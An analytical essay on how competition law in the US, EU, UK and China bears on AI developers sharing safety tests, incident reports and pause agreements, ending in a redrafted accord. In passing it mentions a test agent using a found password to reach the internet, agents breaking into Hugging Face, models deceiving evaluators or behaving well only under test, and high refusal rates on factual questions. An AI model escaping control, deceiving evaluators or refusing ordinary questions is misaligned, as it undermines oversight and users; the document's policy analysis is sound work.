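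The founders of a test have another advantage if they know its questions, because they can train their models on them and score better without making the models any safer. Publishing all the questions would be fair, but every developer could then train on them, and some questions about weapons are dangerous to publish. An independent laboratory should therefore keep the questions secret, even from the developers that paid for them. Competition law requires a transparent procedure for adopting the standard, which the standards body can provide without revealing the questions.

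Open-weight developers publish the files that make up a trained model so that anyone can run it. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can monitor users, block suspicious requests and shut down accounts. An open-weight developer cannot do these things once others have downloaded the model, and users can often train away its refusals. Every open-weight model would therefore fail a standard that required monitoring and account controls, including a model too weak to help anybody build a weapon.

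A fairer standard would measure how much a determined attacker could accomplish with the model as released. An open-weight model could pass if it lacks the dangerous knowledge, perhaps because its developer filtered that knowledge out of the training data, and a closed model that has the knowledge could pass if its safeguards work. A powerful open-weight model might still fail, but its developer would then lose sales because the model is dangerous.

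The distinction also matters under American law. The headings of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), filed in a case about news publishers, separate agreements that fix product features from agreements on standards. The first kind receives a "truncated analysis" and the second a fuller one. A pass mark based on results looks like a standard, while a rule requiring every model to have the same filters and refuse the same requests looks more like fixing a feature, especially if customers would have liked a choice.

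Developers of closed models have a commercial interest in strict rules on open weights, much as the steel companies did in keeping plastic out of the electrical code. The closed developers' safety argument may still be correct. The best protection against a later lawsuit is to let open-weight developers vote, publish the evidence for any rule that excludes them, and let them appeal to people who don't work for their rivals.

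### Clause 1 in three forms

Clause 1 of the sample accord requires each developer to test its new frontier models with a shared protocol. The clause's legality depends on what happens to the results, which it doesn't specify.

In the mildest form of shared testing, the developers publish the results and set no pass mark. Customers learn more and every model stays available, so this version would probably be lawful in all four systems. However, if the agreement to use one protocol stopped a developer from running other tests, or from publishing results that made a rival look bad, the developers would have agreed to limit competition on safety. The agreement should therefore say that the protocol is a minimum. It should also let each developer choose when to publish, because publishing on a fixed date before launch would reveal upcoming models to rivals.

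The second form adds a shared pass mark, perhaps with a seal for models that reach it. This helps customers who can't interpret a table of scores, but it gives the developers more power over rivals. Suppose their models score between 82 and 90, and a cheaper competitor's model scores 78. A pass mark of 80 may be the right level for safety, but it will look suspicious if the three developers chose it after seeing the scores. An independent body should set the mark beforehand and explain it. The test should also be open to developers outside the accord, and everyone should remain free to sell and buy models without the seal. A bank or a cloud company may then insist on the seal, provided that each decides alone.

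In the third form, each developer promises the others that it will not release a model that fails. The test may be the same, but the agreement now keeps a product off the market. **This makes Clause 1 a pause agreement**, even if no rival has to wait and the word "pause" never appears. This is true even if taking the test is voluntary, because the promise binds the developers that made it. To justify holding back a failed model, they would need the arguments already described, such as the ancillary-restraint rule in the United States and the individual exemption elsewhere.

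Developers can get some of the benefit without that promise. The accord could require any developer that releases a failing model to publish the result and explain the decision. The evaluation body could also withdraw its seal from a developer that misrepresented a result. Each developer could separately adopt its own policy against releasing failing models, as long as it stayed free to change the policy without asking its rivals. If three developers announced identical policies on the same day, that could lead a court to infer an agreement.

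Penalties need the same caution. If a developer would lose its vote on the test, or its access to the laboratory, for releasing a failing model, it might hold the model back. A court could then treat the supposedly voluntary standard as a promise not to release failing models.

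## Sharing risk information between rivals

Developers can run a common test without sharing any information with one another until they publish the results. But some warnings are too urgent to wait for publication or too dangerous to make public. Developers would have to share these warnings privately, and courts have long been suspicious of private communication between rivals.

### How an exchange can harm customers by itself

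Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in January because it expects its main rival to launch in February. On a safety call, it learns that the rival's model failed a test and will not be ready before May. It can now wait until April, or launch in January at a higher price. Neither company has promised anything, but customers wait longer or pay more because the developer no longer has to guess what its rival will do.

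Knowing more about rivals does not always make developers more careful. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of a race to build advanced AI. Felstead cites their finding that hostility between teams increases the danger. They also found that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. The model is too simple to predict what real companies will do, but it is a reason to share information about faults rather than progress, which competition law also favours.

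| Information | Why safety staff want it | What it may reveal to a rival | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | To look for the same weakness in their own models | Usually very little | Low |
| Incident reports | To prevent a similar failure | An unreleased model or a customer's identity | Low if the report covers only the fault |
| Evaluation results | To learn whether similar models are dangerous | How strong the next model is | Low for models on sale, high for unreleased ones |
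| Training methods | To copy safeguards that work | Research that gives a company its lead | Moderate |
| Compute plans | To check that nobody is training in secret | Future capacity and the likely date of the next model | High |
| Release dates | To schedule checks before a launch | How long customers will lack an alternative | Very high |

Training methods are the hardest to classify. A technique for removing information about viruses from training data protects the public and has little effect on sales. But a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Companies that must share every such technique with their rivals have less reason to develop new ones. Publishing a method avoids part of this problem, because smaller developers can use it too.

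Developers in a joint pause would want to see one another's compute plans, but an independent inspector could instead examine the data centres and report only whether each company was complying with the pause.

### When US law condemns an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, but an agreement to exchange information counts. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), eighteen companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. When one asked another what it had last charged a particular customer, the other usually answered, expecting the same favour in return. They had not agreed on what to charge, but the Supreme Court ruled against them because the exchange had weakened price competition.

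In *Gypsum* (1978), the US Supreme Court said that exchanges of information between competitors are not per se illegal. Plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering. The Court said such exchanges can make a market more efficient, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. A few companies dominate frontier AI, so the industry's structure would count against developers, and they would have to rely on the nature of the information they share.

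In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an Exxon employee sued fourteen oil companies, which employed 80–90% of the industry's workforce, for exchanging detailed data on the pay of managers and specialists. The federal appeals court in New York let the case proceed even though she did not allege an agreement on what to pay. The court was most concerned about data that was current or forward-looking, identified particular companies, and was hidden from employees. An incident report shared privately between AI developers is also current, company-specific and secret. The developers' best answer is that a description of a software fault does not help anyone set a price.

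US policy statements about health care once gave companies a safe harbour for exchanging data, and lawyers in other industries relied on it too. According to ICLE, an independent third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five contributors. No contributor could supply more than 25% of it, and participants could see only aggregated results. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. The sample accord could not have qualified anyway, because it has only three signatories and at least one would have to supply a third or more of the data.

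Using an intermediary does not by itself make an exchange of information lawful. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department objected that the software used competing landlords' private data. ICLE explains that a proposed settlement would let the software use a landlord's own data and public information. An AI safety body that collected developers' launch plans and then advised each one on timing would have much the same problem.

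### The stricter European approach

In June 2001, five Dutch mobile operators met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for an infringement. An exchange can be a restriction by object if it removes uncertainty about when and how a company will change its conduct, even without a direct link to consumer prices. The Court also presumes that companies use what they learn from each other if they stay in the market. A developer that heard a rival's launch date on a safety call would therefore have to prove that it had not used the date.

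*Banco BPN* (2024) concerned fourteen Portuguese banks that had exchanged planned lending terms and recent loan volumes for more than ten years. Portugal's competition authority fined them €225 million in total without alleging any wider cartel. The Court of Justice confirmed that an exchange can by itself be a restriction by object if the information is confidential and strategic, for example because it reveals what a company intends to do. A Lisbon court later cancelled the fines because the authority had run out of time, but the Court of Justice's interpretation stands.

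The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat future prices, production capacity, business strategy and new product features as especially sensitive. Release dates and compute plans easily fit that list, but a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) does not. Under the guidelines, a company that receives a rival's plans without objecting may share the liability, even if it never asked for them and revealed nothing itself.

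UK courts still generally follow *T-Mobile* but need not follow *Banco BPN*, and the CMA's guidance is close to the Commission's. In China, Article 17 does not list information exchange as a separate violation, but SAMR's rules treat it as evidence of coordination.

### The cybersecurity precedent

American companies once hesitated to warn one another about hackers because they worried about antitrust law, as AI developers now say they do about sharing risk information. According to Just Security, the Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that lawyers had told companies that sharing cyber threat information with competitors might raise antitrust concerns. In April of that year, the agencies issued a joint statement saying antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

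The agencies reasoned that threat information is technical. A malware signature, for example, is a pattern that identifies a malicious program and reveals nothing about a company's future prices. The agencies promised to apply the rule of reason and cited the favourable 2000 letter to the power industry. They do not appear to have withdrawn the statement.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes, or help one another prevent, investigate or reduce a cyber threat. An indicator might describe a security flaw or a method of exploiting it, and a defensive measure might be a filter that blocks attacks. Companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. They still may not fix prices,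 divide markets, organise boycotts, or exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. The Act also limits other lawsuits over sharing and exempts what companies give the government from freedom-of-information requests.

This protection has become unreliable. The antitrust exemption lapsed when the Act expired on 30 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse. In February 2026 Congress renewed the Act retroactively until the end of September (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The current stopgap runs only until 11 December. Retroactive renewal protects companies that kept sharing during a lapse, but their lawyers could not have known at the time that Congress would grant it.

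On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the defence bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, objects for reasons unrelated to competition. He insists that a long renewal include limits on a federal cybersecurity agency that he accuses of threatening free speech.

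Even if the Act were permanent, it would not cover most AI risks, because it defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a computer system or the information in it. Developers can use the Act to share details of an attempt to steal a model, and probably also of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the Act probably does not cover a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a virus, because the jailbreak does not harm a computer system. The Act also does not cover a model that deceives its evaluators, or a test showing that an unreleased model could help with a biological attack. The information clause of the Schiff-Banks bill would cover most of these cases.

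### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025, without waiting for Congress, AI developers in the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. Their lawyers helped define its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

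The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, evaluating models and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. A member may use a rival's jailbreak to repair its own model, but not to plan a sales campaign against the rival. This restriction helps in court because it shows that the exchange serves a purpose other than reducing competition, but it is hard to enforce because engineers still know a rival's secrets when they move to another project.

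Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities, according to the Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements, but it has published few details, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share.

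Sharing information about capabilities of concern is the riskiest part of the agreement, because rivals can learn how far ahead a member is. For example, they would learn this from a warning that one member's unreleased model can do a month of skilled hacking in a day. A warning that models in general have begun to find a certain kind of software flaw is useful and fairly harmless.

The Forum's limited membership is another weakness. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not belong to it. A start-up that never hears about a dangerous flaw may harm the public and may lose customers to members that fixed the flaw months earlier. Sharing with outsiders would reduce both problems, and the Forum plans to try it, starting with other frontier companies.

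### Distillation

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to make cheaper versions of their own models. They object when others break their terms of service to copy a model this way on a large scale, because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

A copier can spread its questions across several providers so that none of them notices an unusual pattern. The providers could detect this by comparing account details, network addresses, behaviour and "hashed" prompts. Just Security takes this list from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A hash is a short code computed from a text. If two companies find the same codes in their records, they know they received the same prompts, without showing each other what their other customers wrote.

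Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation and that it was unclear what they could do, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He did not say that the law prohibited them from discussing it. In his written statement, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), he asked for guidance on distillation in particular.

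The members' caution seems excessive for identifying copiers but reasonable for acting against them. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had shared information about builders who used contracts for particular jobs to obtain more cement than those jobs needed. The Supreme Court allowed the exchange because it helped each company protect itself from fraud. Developers could make the same argument for sharing information about fake accounts. But if three developers agree to ban the same customer, they may be organising a boycott, and the customer may be a legitimate business that one of them would have served. Each developer should therefore decide alone what to do about a suspicious account.

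An agreement on what counts as wrongful distillation would be riskier still. The developers sell expensive models, and distillation helps others offer cheap ones. If the developers jointly adopted a broad definition, they could cite security to keep small American competitors from training on their models' outputs.

It is unclear whether the 2015 Act protects sharing information about distillation. The Act excludes conduct that "solely" breaks a consumer's terms of service, which may describe some distillation. Information about copiers who also use false identities or stolen passwords is more likely to qualify.

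### The 2025 cross-tests

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and in August both published their findings. Each company ran its own tests and relaxed some of the safeguards on its models so that the other could examine them more closely. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, refusing as many as 70% in some tests, while OpenAI's own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

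The exercise would be easy to defend because the models were already on sale, the public could read the results, and neither company promised to change or delay anything. Customers could use the findings to choose between the two, so the tests probably increased competition.

Testing a model before release could prevent more harm than testing it afterwards, but it would also reveal more to a rival. Felstead notes that a competitor with access to an unreleased model may be able to infer market-sensitive information. A tester would learn that the model existed and was nearly finished, and within a day would know how well it wrote code. To reduce this problem, an outside evaluator could run both companies' tests and report only the dangerous failures. If the companies want their own staff to do the testing, they could wait until the model's developer has publicly announced the launch, though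 that leaves little time to fix any problems they find.

### Clause 2 of the sample accord

Clause 2 requires incident reports within 72 hours but doesn't define a serious incident or limit what a report may contain. A careless engineer could therefore comply with the clause and still break competition law.

Suppose an agent under test finds a password in a log file and uses it to reach the internet. The engineer's first draft says that this happened in the sixth week of training the company's next flagship model, which uses twice the computing power of the current one and will now miss its March launch. The two rivals need to know about the log file and how the agent used the password, but not about the flagship, its computing power or March. The developers could sort the contents of a report like this:

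| Content | Treatment |
|---|---|
| How the fault works, and which software or safeguard it affects | Send to both rivals within 72 hours |
| How to detect it, what harm it has done, and any repair that works | Send to both rivals within 72 hours |
| The underlying cause, including any training method involved | Send after confirming it, and only as far as rivals need it to avoid the fault |
| The unreleased model's name, size and test scores | Give only to an independent body |
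| Near-misses and the number of incidents | Give to the independent body, which reports general trends each quarter |
| Launch dates, compute plans, prices, costs and customers' names | Leave out |

Splitting the report into an early alert and a later explanation also makes it more accurate. The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies have to give the cause before they have had time to find it. If the fault lies in another company's software, the developer should warn that company at the same time, so that it can start fixing the fault before it becomes widely known.

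The reports should go to named safety and security staff who have no role in pricing or sales. It is harder to keep these staff out of launch decisions, because safety staff at a frontier developer often help decide whether a model is ready. The independent body should therefore check each report and remove anything that reveals a rival's plans before forwarding it. For urgent warnings, an on-call lawyer could do this within hours.

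When only three companies share reports, removing the sender's name does little to hide who sent one, because each recipient knows it was one of the other two. Sharing only totals has a similar weakness, since a developer that had five of a quarter's twelve incidents knows that its two rivals had seven between them. Admitting more developers would make both precautions more effective and would answer the complaint that the largest companies keep safety information to themselves.

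If a report mistakenly includes a launch date, the recipient should object in writing, delete the passage and record who saw it.

With these limits, clause 2 would probably be lawful in all four systems without an exemption. But clause 3 depends on a message that a particular rival's model has failed its test and will be at least 60 days late, and the limits exclude that message. The developers could send it separately, but could defend doing so only if they could also defend the pause.

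## Drafting one agreement for four legal systems

Clause 3 of the sample accord needs a new design because it depends on a message that a lawful incident report would leave out. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would require developers "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions, which makes the drafting harder. A pause is more useful if it covers more countries, but more competition authorities can then object to it.

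### Why several laws apply to one pause

A San Francisco developer that holds back a model worldwide affects customers in Chicago, Berlin and Leeds on the same day. The US Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, which limits how far American antitrust law reaches abroad, would not exempt a worldwide delay, because the delay directly affects American subscribers. The Act keeps foreign trade other than imports outside the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on trade within the United States, on imports or on an American exporter's business, and that effect gives rise to the plaintiff's claim. If three developers delayed a model only in Japan, the Act would probably keep most claims out of American courts.

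The Act does limit who can sue in the United States. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court held that foreign customers of a worldwide vitamin cartel could not recover their losses under American law where those losses were independent of the cartel's effects in the United States. A subscriber in Berlin would therefore normally have to sue in Europe.

EU competition law has two tests for whether it applies to conduct abroad. Under the implementation test from *Wood Pulp*, it applies to a foreign cartel if its members carry it out in the EU, for example by selling there at the agreed price. This test is hard to apply to a pause because developers that withhold a model are not selling it. The qualified effects test can cover a pause because it applies to conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU, wherever the companies acted.

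*Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, also involved delayed products. Intel had paid computer makers to delay, cancel or restrict products that used a rival's chips. It argued that EU law did not reach its agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese company, about chips for delivery in China. The Court disagreed and endorsed the effects test for the first time, according to Competition Bulletin (2017). The Court accepted that probable effects were enough and judged Intel's strategy as a whole. Developers would therefore find it hard to argue that each 60-day hold was too small to count.

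The UK now applies much the same effects test. Article 2 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law is broader as written, because it does not require the effect to be substantial or foreseeable.

Intel also complained that overlapping jurisdiction could lead to double punishment. EU law offers little protection against that. In *Showa Denko* (2006), a case about a worldwide cartel in graphite electrodes, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission does not have to take into account penalties imposed by countries outside the EU.

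### Why clearance in one country does not bind another

Two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), several American states accused London reinsurers of a boycott, and the reinsurers argued that British law permitted their conduct. The US Supreme Court found no conflict, because British law did not require them to do anything that American law prohibited. An American court would probably reject the same argument from developers that relied on a British exclusion order. In the EU, the equivalent precedent for developers that rely on an American exemption is *Wood Pulp*.

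Companies are in a stronger position if a government orders them to act than if it only permits them to. In 2021 the federal appeals court in New York threw out a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese vitamin C makers because it found that Chinese law had required them to fix prices. Foreign courts might show similar respect for a pause ordered by a government.

Clearances may also come with different conditions. Suppose the US Justice Department accepts a 60-day hold, but the European Commission accepts a hold only until the model passes a retest. If the model passed within 60 days, the developers could end the hold everywhere or launch in Europe first. A criminal could then use the model in Europe to attack a power grid in Texas. Launching in Europe first would therefore defeat the purpose of the hold, so in practice the strictest authority would set the terms worldwide.

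An American exemption might give foreign authorities evidence against the developers. A notice under the Schiff-Banks bill would describe the risk and the scope of the delay, which would be strong evidence of a restriction by object in Europe. The Justice Department would have to keep the notice secret, but the developers would have copies, and the European Commission can demand documents from companies it is investigating. Customers who sued in Europe could also ask the court to order the companies to disclose the notice.

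Developers should therefore write each notice assuming that all four authorities will read it, and describe the agreement to each in the same words. If a company told US regulators that its rivals had promised to wait, but told EU regulators that each remained free to launch, it would damage its credibility with both.

### The redrafted accord

The stronger version relies on an independent evaluator, which runs the tests and has a separate desk for incident reports.

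| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests | Each developer will test its new frontier models with one shared test protocol. | Before releasing a new frontier model, each developer will have the evaluator test it for the dangers listed in the annex. The evaluator adopts the protocol after public consultation, sets the pass mark before testing any model, and publishes each result when the model is released. Any developer may take the test on the same terms. Developers may also run stricter tests and publish the results. |
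| 2. Incidents | Each developer will report any serious incident to the other two within 72 hours. | If a model or agent causes one of the harms listed in the annex, or escapes its developer's control, the developer will describe the fault, how to detect it and any repair to the incident desk. The desk removes launch dates, compute plans, prices, customers' names and details of unreleased models. It forwards the rest to every member's safety staff within 72 hours of the developer's discovery. They may use it only to find and fix faults. |
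| 3. Holds | If a model fails the test, its developer will hold it for 60 days, and the other two will hold comparable models for the same period. | If a model fails, its developer will not release it with the dangerous capability until the evaluator confirms that the danger is under control, or until 60 days have passed, whichever comes first. The evaluator publishes a warning that describes the capability but does not name the developer or the model. Each other developer decides for itself whether to retest or delay its own models, and publishes its decision within ten days. |

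In the earlier power-grid example, the original clause 3 delayed the second developer's model for 60 days, although the model had passed the test and was due for release the following week. Under the redraft, the evaluator publishes a warning about grid attacks on Monday, and the second developer can request a retest for that capability. If the retest takes four days and the model passes, it launches on time, but if it fails, the developer must hold it.

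The second developer could also launch without a retest. This is the main drawback of the redraft, because a dangerous model could go on sale before anyone found the danger. The evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping staff free for urgent retests, and the duty to publish a decision puts some public pressure on the developer to wait. The original clause would have prevented the launch, but it would also have delayed every harmless model of similar strength and would probably fail in court.

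Clause 3 no longer depends on telling competitors that one rival's model has failed. They may still guess whose model the warning is about, especially if an expected launch does not happen, but they would have noticed the missed launch anyway.

### What the independent evaluator adds

The evaluator resembles the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests could support a "colourable argument" for applying the rule of reason, by analogy with industries whose products cannot exist unless rivals cooperate. The analogy fits the tests better than it fits the promise to pause after another developer's failure, so the redraft keeps the auditor and drops that promise.

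After *Toys "R" Us*, separate contracts with the evaluator would by themselves give the developers little legal protection. The evaluator's independence matters more, so the developers should pay the evaluator several years in advance, and people who do not work for the developers should hold most of the votes on its board.

Using an independent evaluator has a drawback for safety, because many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer. The evaluator could question these employees about the model without letting them score the model's test results.

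One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns under existing law. Felstead raises the possibility that the mutual auditor could itself qualify as a standards body under the 2004 Act. That status would help with clause 1 but would not protect the developers' own promises in clause 3.

Article 19 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law could expose the evaluator itself to penalties. A Chinese version of the accord should therefore limit the evaluator to publishing results and rely on the government's registration process to keep a failed model off the market.

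*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 also relies on outside auditors, whose reports would go to a committee of each company's board. These audits do not require a company to react when a rival's model fails, which keeps the competition risk low but gives a cautious developer no assurance that the others will wait.

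Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A competition lawyer would want the auditors to do the policing. Companies that police their rivals need to know what their rivals plan and have some way to punish them, and a plaintiff would cite both as signs of a cartel.

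### Triggers, expiry and the right to leave

The annex should list only dangers that are likely to count as a reason for delay under all four systems, such as substantial help with biological weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure. Both are covered risks under the Schiff-Banks bill. Evaluators can also test for them, which gives the developers the specific evidence they would need for an exemption in Europe or China. A vaguer trigger such as "serious safety concerns" would cover more dangers, but the developers could use it to justify a delay whenever they wanted one.

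A short list will miss dangers that nobody foresaw or that no test measures reliably, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The evaluator could still publish a warning and alert governments, but the accord would not require a hold.

The 60-day limit has a more obvious drawback, since a model may still be dangerous on day 61. An open-ended hold would be safer but much harder to defend, because nobody could tell how much output customers would lose. The redraft uses the 60 days to give governments time to act. The evaluator notifies them when the hold begins and, if the danger remains after 60 days, publishes that finding. The European Commission could then restrict the model under the AI Act. Expiry is riskier in the UK, where the government has no power to stop a release, and in the US, where officials might have to rely on persuasion.

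The accord should lapse after two years unless the developers renew it. They would then have to consider whether the tests still measured anything useful, and the authorities could review the evidence from the first two years.

A right to leave makes the accord look more voluntary, but the developer with the strongest reason to leave is the one whose model has just failed. The redraft therefore lets a member leave at any time but keeps it bound by any hold that has already begun. This makes clause 3 somewhat harder to defend, because it binds a company that wants to sell. The added safety seems worth that risk, since the exception lasts at most 60 days and affects one model. A 90-day notice period would be worse because it would also bind the departing developer's next models, which might be safe.

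### Who may join

Open membership helps the accord meet the EU's conditions for standards and answers the complaint that the leaders are shutting out newcomers. But each new member is another company that could leak a report about an unrepaired fault. The accord can let any developer take the test but send incident reports only to members that meet published security requirements. The evaluator should decide who meets them, since the existing members have a commercial interest in refusing a rival.

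Chinese developers are the hardest case. If the accord excludes them for their nationality, it will look like a boycott and may attract SAMR's attention. If it admits them, the American members may lose protection under the Schiff-Banks bill, which treats some Chinese access to advanced AI as a risk in itself. Export controls may also prevent American companies from sending them technical details. The safest approach is to offer Chinese developers the test on the same terms as everyone else, and to share incident reports with those that meet the same security requirements, unless the law forbids it. Some Chinese developers will probably not receive the reports, which is a loss if their models have the same faults.

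### Rules for the talks

The structure that Hanley and Rao want for safety talks is a practical starting point, because the developers are already talking. But good procedure cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. Having a lawyer present and keeping full minutes would not excuse three companies that agreed on a launch date.

The ban on discussing prices and customers needs examples, because some forbidden subjects sound like safety measures. Felstead describes developers that promise not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research, which a court could treat as price fixing. Felstead also warns against specialisation, in which one developer serves businesses and another consumers. Developers may usually divide up research, so that one studies biological misuse and another cyberattacks, but the agreement should make clear that each remains free to sell any product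 to anyone.

This ban also has a drawback. The best safeguard for a powerful model may be to sell it only to customers the developer has vetted, and developers would learn from comparing their decisions about particular customers. Under the redraft, the evaluator could publish general vetting criteria, which each developer would apply on its own.

A competition lawyer should approve each meeting's agenda, attend, and stop any discussion that strays from the agenda. Engineers may speak less freely with a lawyer present, and they will have to wait until one is available. Written rules can cover routine technical exchanges, so a lawyer needs to attend only meetings about test results or timing.

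In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice confirmed that advice from a company's own lawyers is not confidential in the Commission's competition investigations. Confidentiality covers only advice from independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (EEA). The Commission could therefore read an American in-house lawyer's memo about the weak points of clause 3, even if a US court would keep it secret. Developers should ask independent EEA-qualified lawyers for that advice.

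Filtering incident reports takes time, and a delay during an attack could make the damage worse. In an emergency, a developer should be able to send technical details directly to its rivals' security staff, with a copy to the incident desk, which would check the message afterwards.

Notifying the authorities need not delay a hold if the developers don't have to wait for a reply, but it means more people know about an unreleased danger. The notice can give only the type of danger and the dates of the hold. Officials who need the technical evidence can inspect it at the evaluator's premises.

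### Verification and penalties

A developer will not trust a pause that nobody checks or enforces. But as Felstead points out, the same checks and penalties prove to a court that the companies have an agreement. An effective penalty also has to be large. If a developer could earn an extra $200 million by launching while its rivals waited, and they had an 80% chance of proving the breach, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter it. A contract that made a company pay its rivals that much for launching too early would give a plaintiff strong evidence.

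Vague wording would make it harder for the developers to prove, under EU, UK and Chinese law, that a restriction was necessary. The redraft therefore states the agreement openly. It uses strict enforcement only for promises that do not limit output.

Inspectors can check that each developer submitted every new frontier model, released the version the evaluator tested, and reported incidents on time. A developer that cheated would pay a fixed sum to the evaluator and could lose its seal of approval. These penalties make the test results more reliable without keeping a product off the market.

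The only sanction for breaking the hold itself is publicity. If a developer releases a failed model early, the evaluator announces it the same day. That may deter a company that sells to banks and governments, but it probably won't stop one that expects to gain a decisive lead.

Verified tests and published decisions give some assurance to a developer that would stop if it were confident its rivals would too. If a developer would rather carry on while the others stop, it takes a serious penalty to deter it, and in the United States rivals cannot safely impose one by contract. The government would have to order the developers to stop, or use section 708 of the Defense Production Act to approve an agreement that includes penalties.

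The developers may jointly ask for such an order. Their request could include a full draft of a joint hold on comparable models, with government inspectors and fines payable to the state. They should not sign the draft, even if it would take effect only after official approval, because EU law can treat a conditional agreement between competitors as an infringement.

### Risk by clause and legal system

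The grades below apply to the redrafted clauses before any authority has cleared them. The last row shows the risk of restoring the duty to hold back rivals' models.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1: tests | Low. The test is open to all and helps customers compare models. | Low. Participation is open, the procedure is transparent and nobody has to join. | Low. The CMA applies essentially the same conditions as the EU. | Low to moderate. A common product standard can qualify for exemption, but SAMR has wide discretion. |
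| Clause 2: incidents | Low. A description of a fault does not help anyone set a price. | Low to moderate. One launch date that slips through can be an infringement. | Low to moderate. Courts still generally follow the older EU cases. | Low to moderate. SAMR treats exchanges of information as evidence of coordination. |
| Clause 3: a developer's own failed model | Moderate to high. The test may justify the hold, but publishing the result is a milder measure. | Moderate. An exemption is realistic if the developer uses the time to repair the model. | Moderate. The exemption is similar, and an exclusion order could remove most of the risk. | High. Article 17 prohibits limits on sales, and the developers cannot get formal clearance. |
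| Omitted: rivals' comparable models | Very high. A court may hold it per se illegal, and safety is a doubtful defence. | High. A retest would achieve much the same with less delay. | High without an exclusion order, for the same reason as in the EU. | Very high. It resembles the joint control of output that SAMR stopped in the polysilicon industry. |

### The order in which to seek clearance

The tests and incident reports need little protection and could use the quicker US routes. A hold needs more protection, and the public has more reason to want officials to oversee it. One of the Chamber's experts thought a business review letter "well suited to the issue" but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. That is another reason to begin with the clauses that are easiest to approve.

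1. Finish the text of clauses 1 and 2, but do not sign it or start carrying it out. The Justice Department reviews only proposed conduct.
2. Submit the same text to the Justice Department, the European Commission and the CMA in the same month. Three applications in succession, each as slow as Avanci's, would take two years. Give the authorities permission to discuss the application with one another, so that they can avoid incompatible conditions.
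3. Consult SAMR and China's industry ministry at the same time if a Chinese developer wants to join or the accord affects customers in China.
4. If the replies are favourable, sign and publish the two clauses, then register the testing venture in the United States within 90 days.
5. Run the tests for six months. Record how many models fail, how long repairs take and how often a fault in one model also appears in others.
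6. Use those records to apply for clearance of clause 3. If most repairs take three weeks, shorten the 60-day limit before applying. If an authority objects to the clause, replace it everywhere with separate company policies that each developer can change without asking the others.
7. Publish the text of clause 3 in an official gazette before the first hold, to protect individuals from the UK's criminal cartel offence.
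8. If the records show that dangerous faults often appear in several developers' models at once, ask governments to order joint holds.
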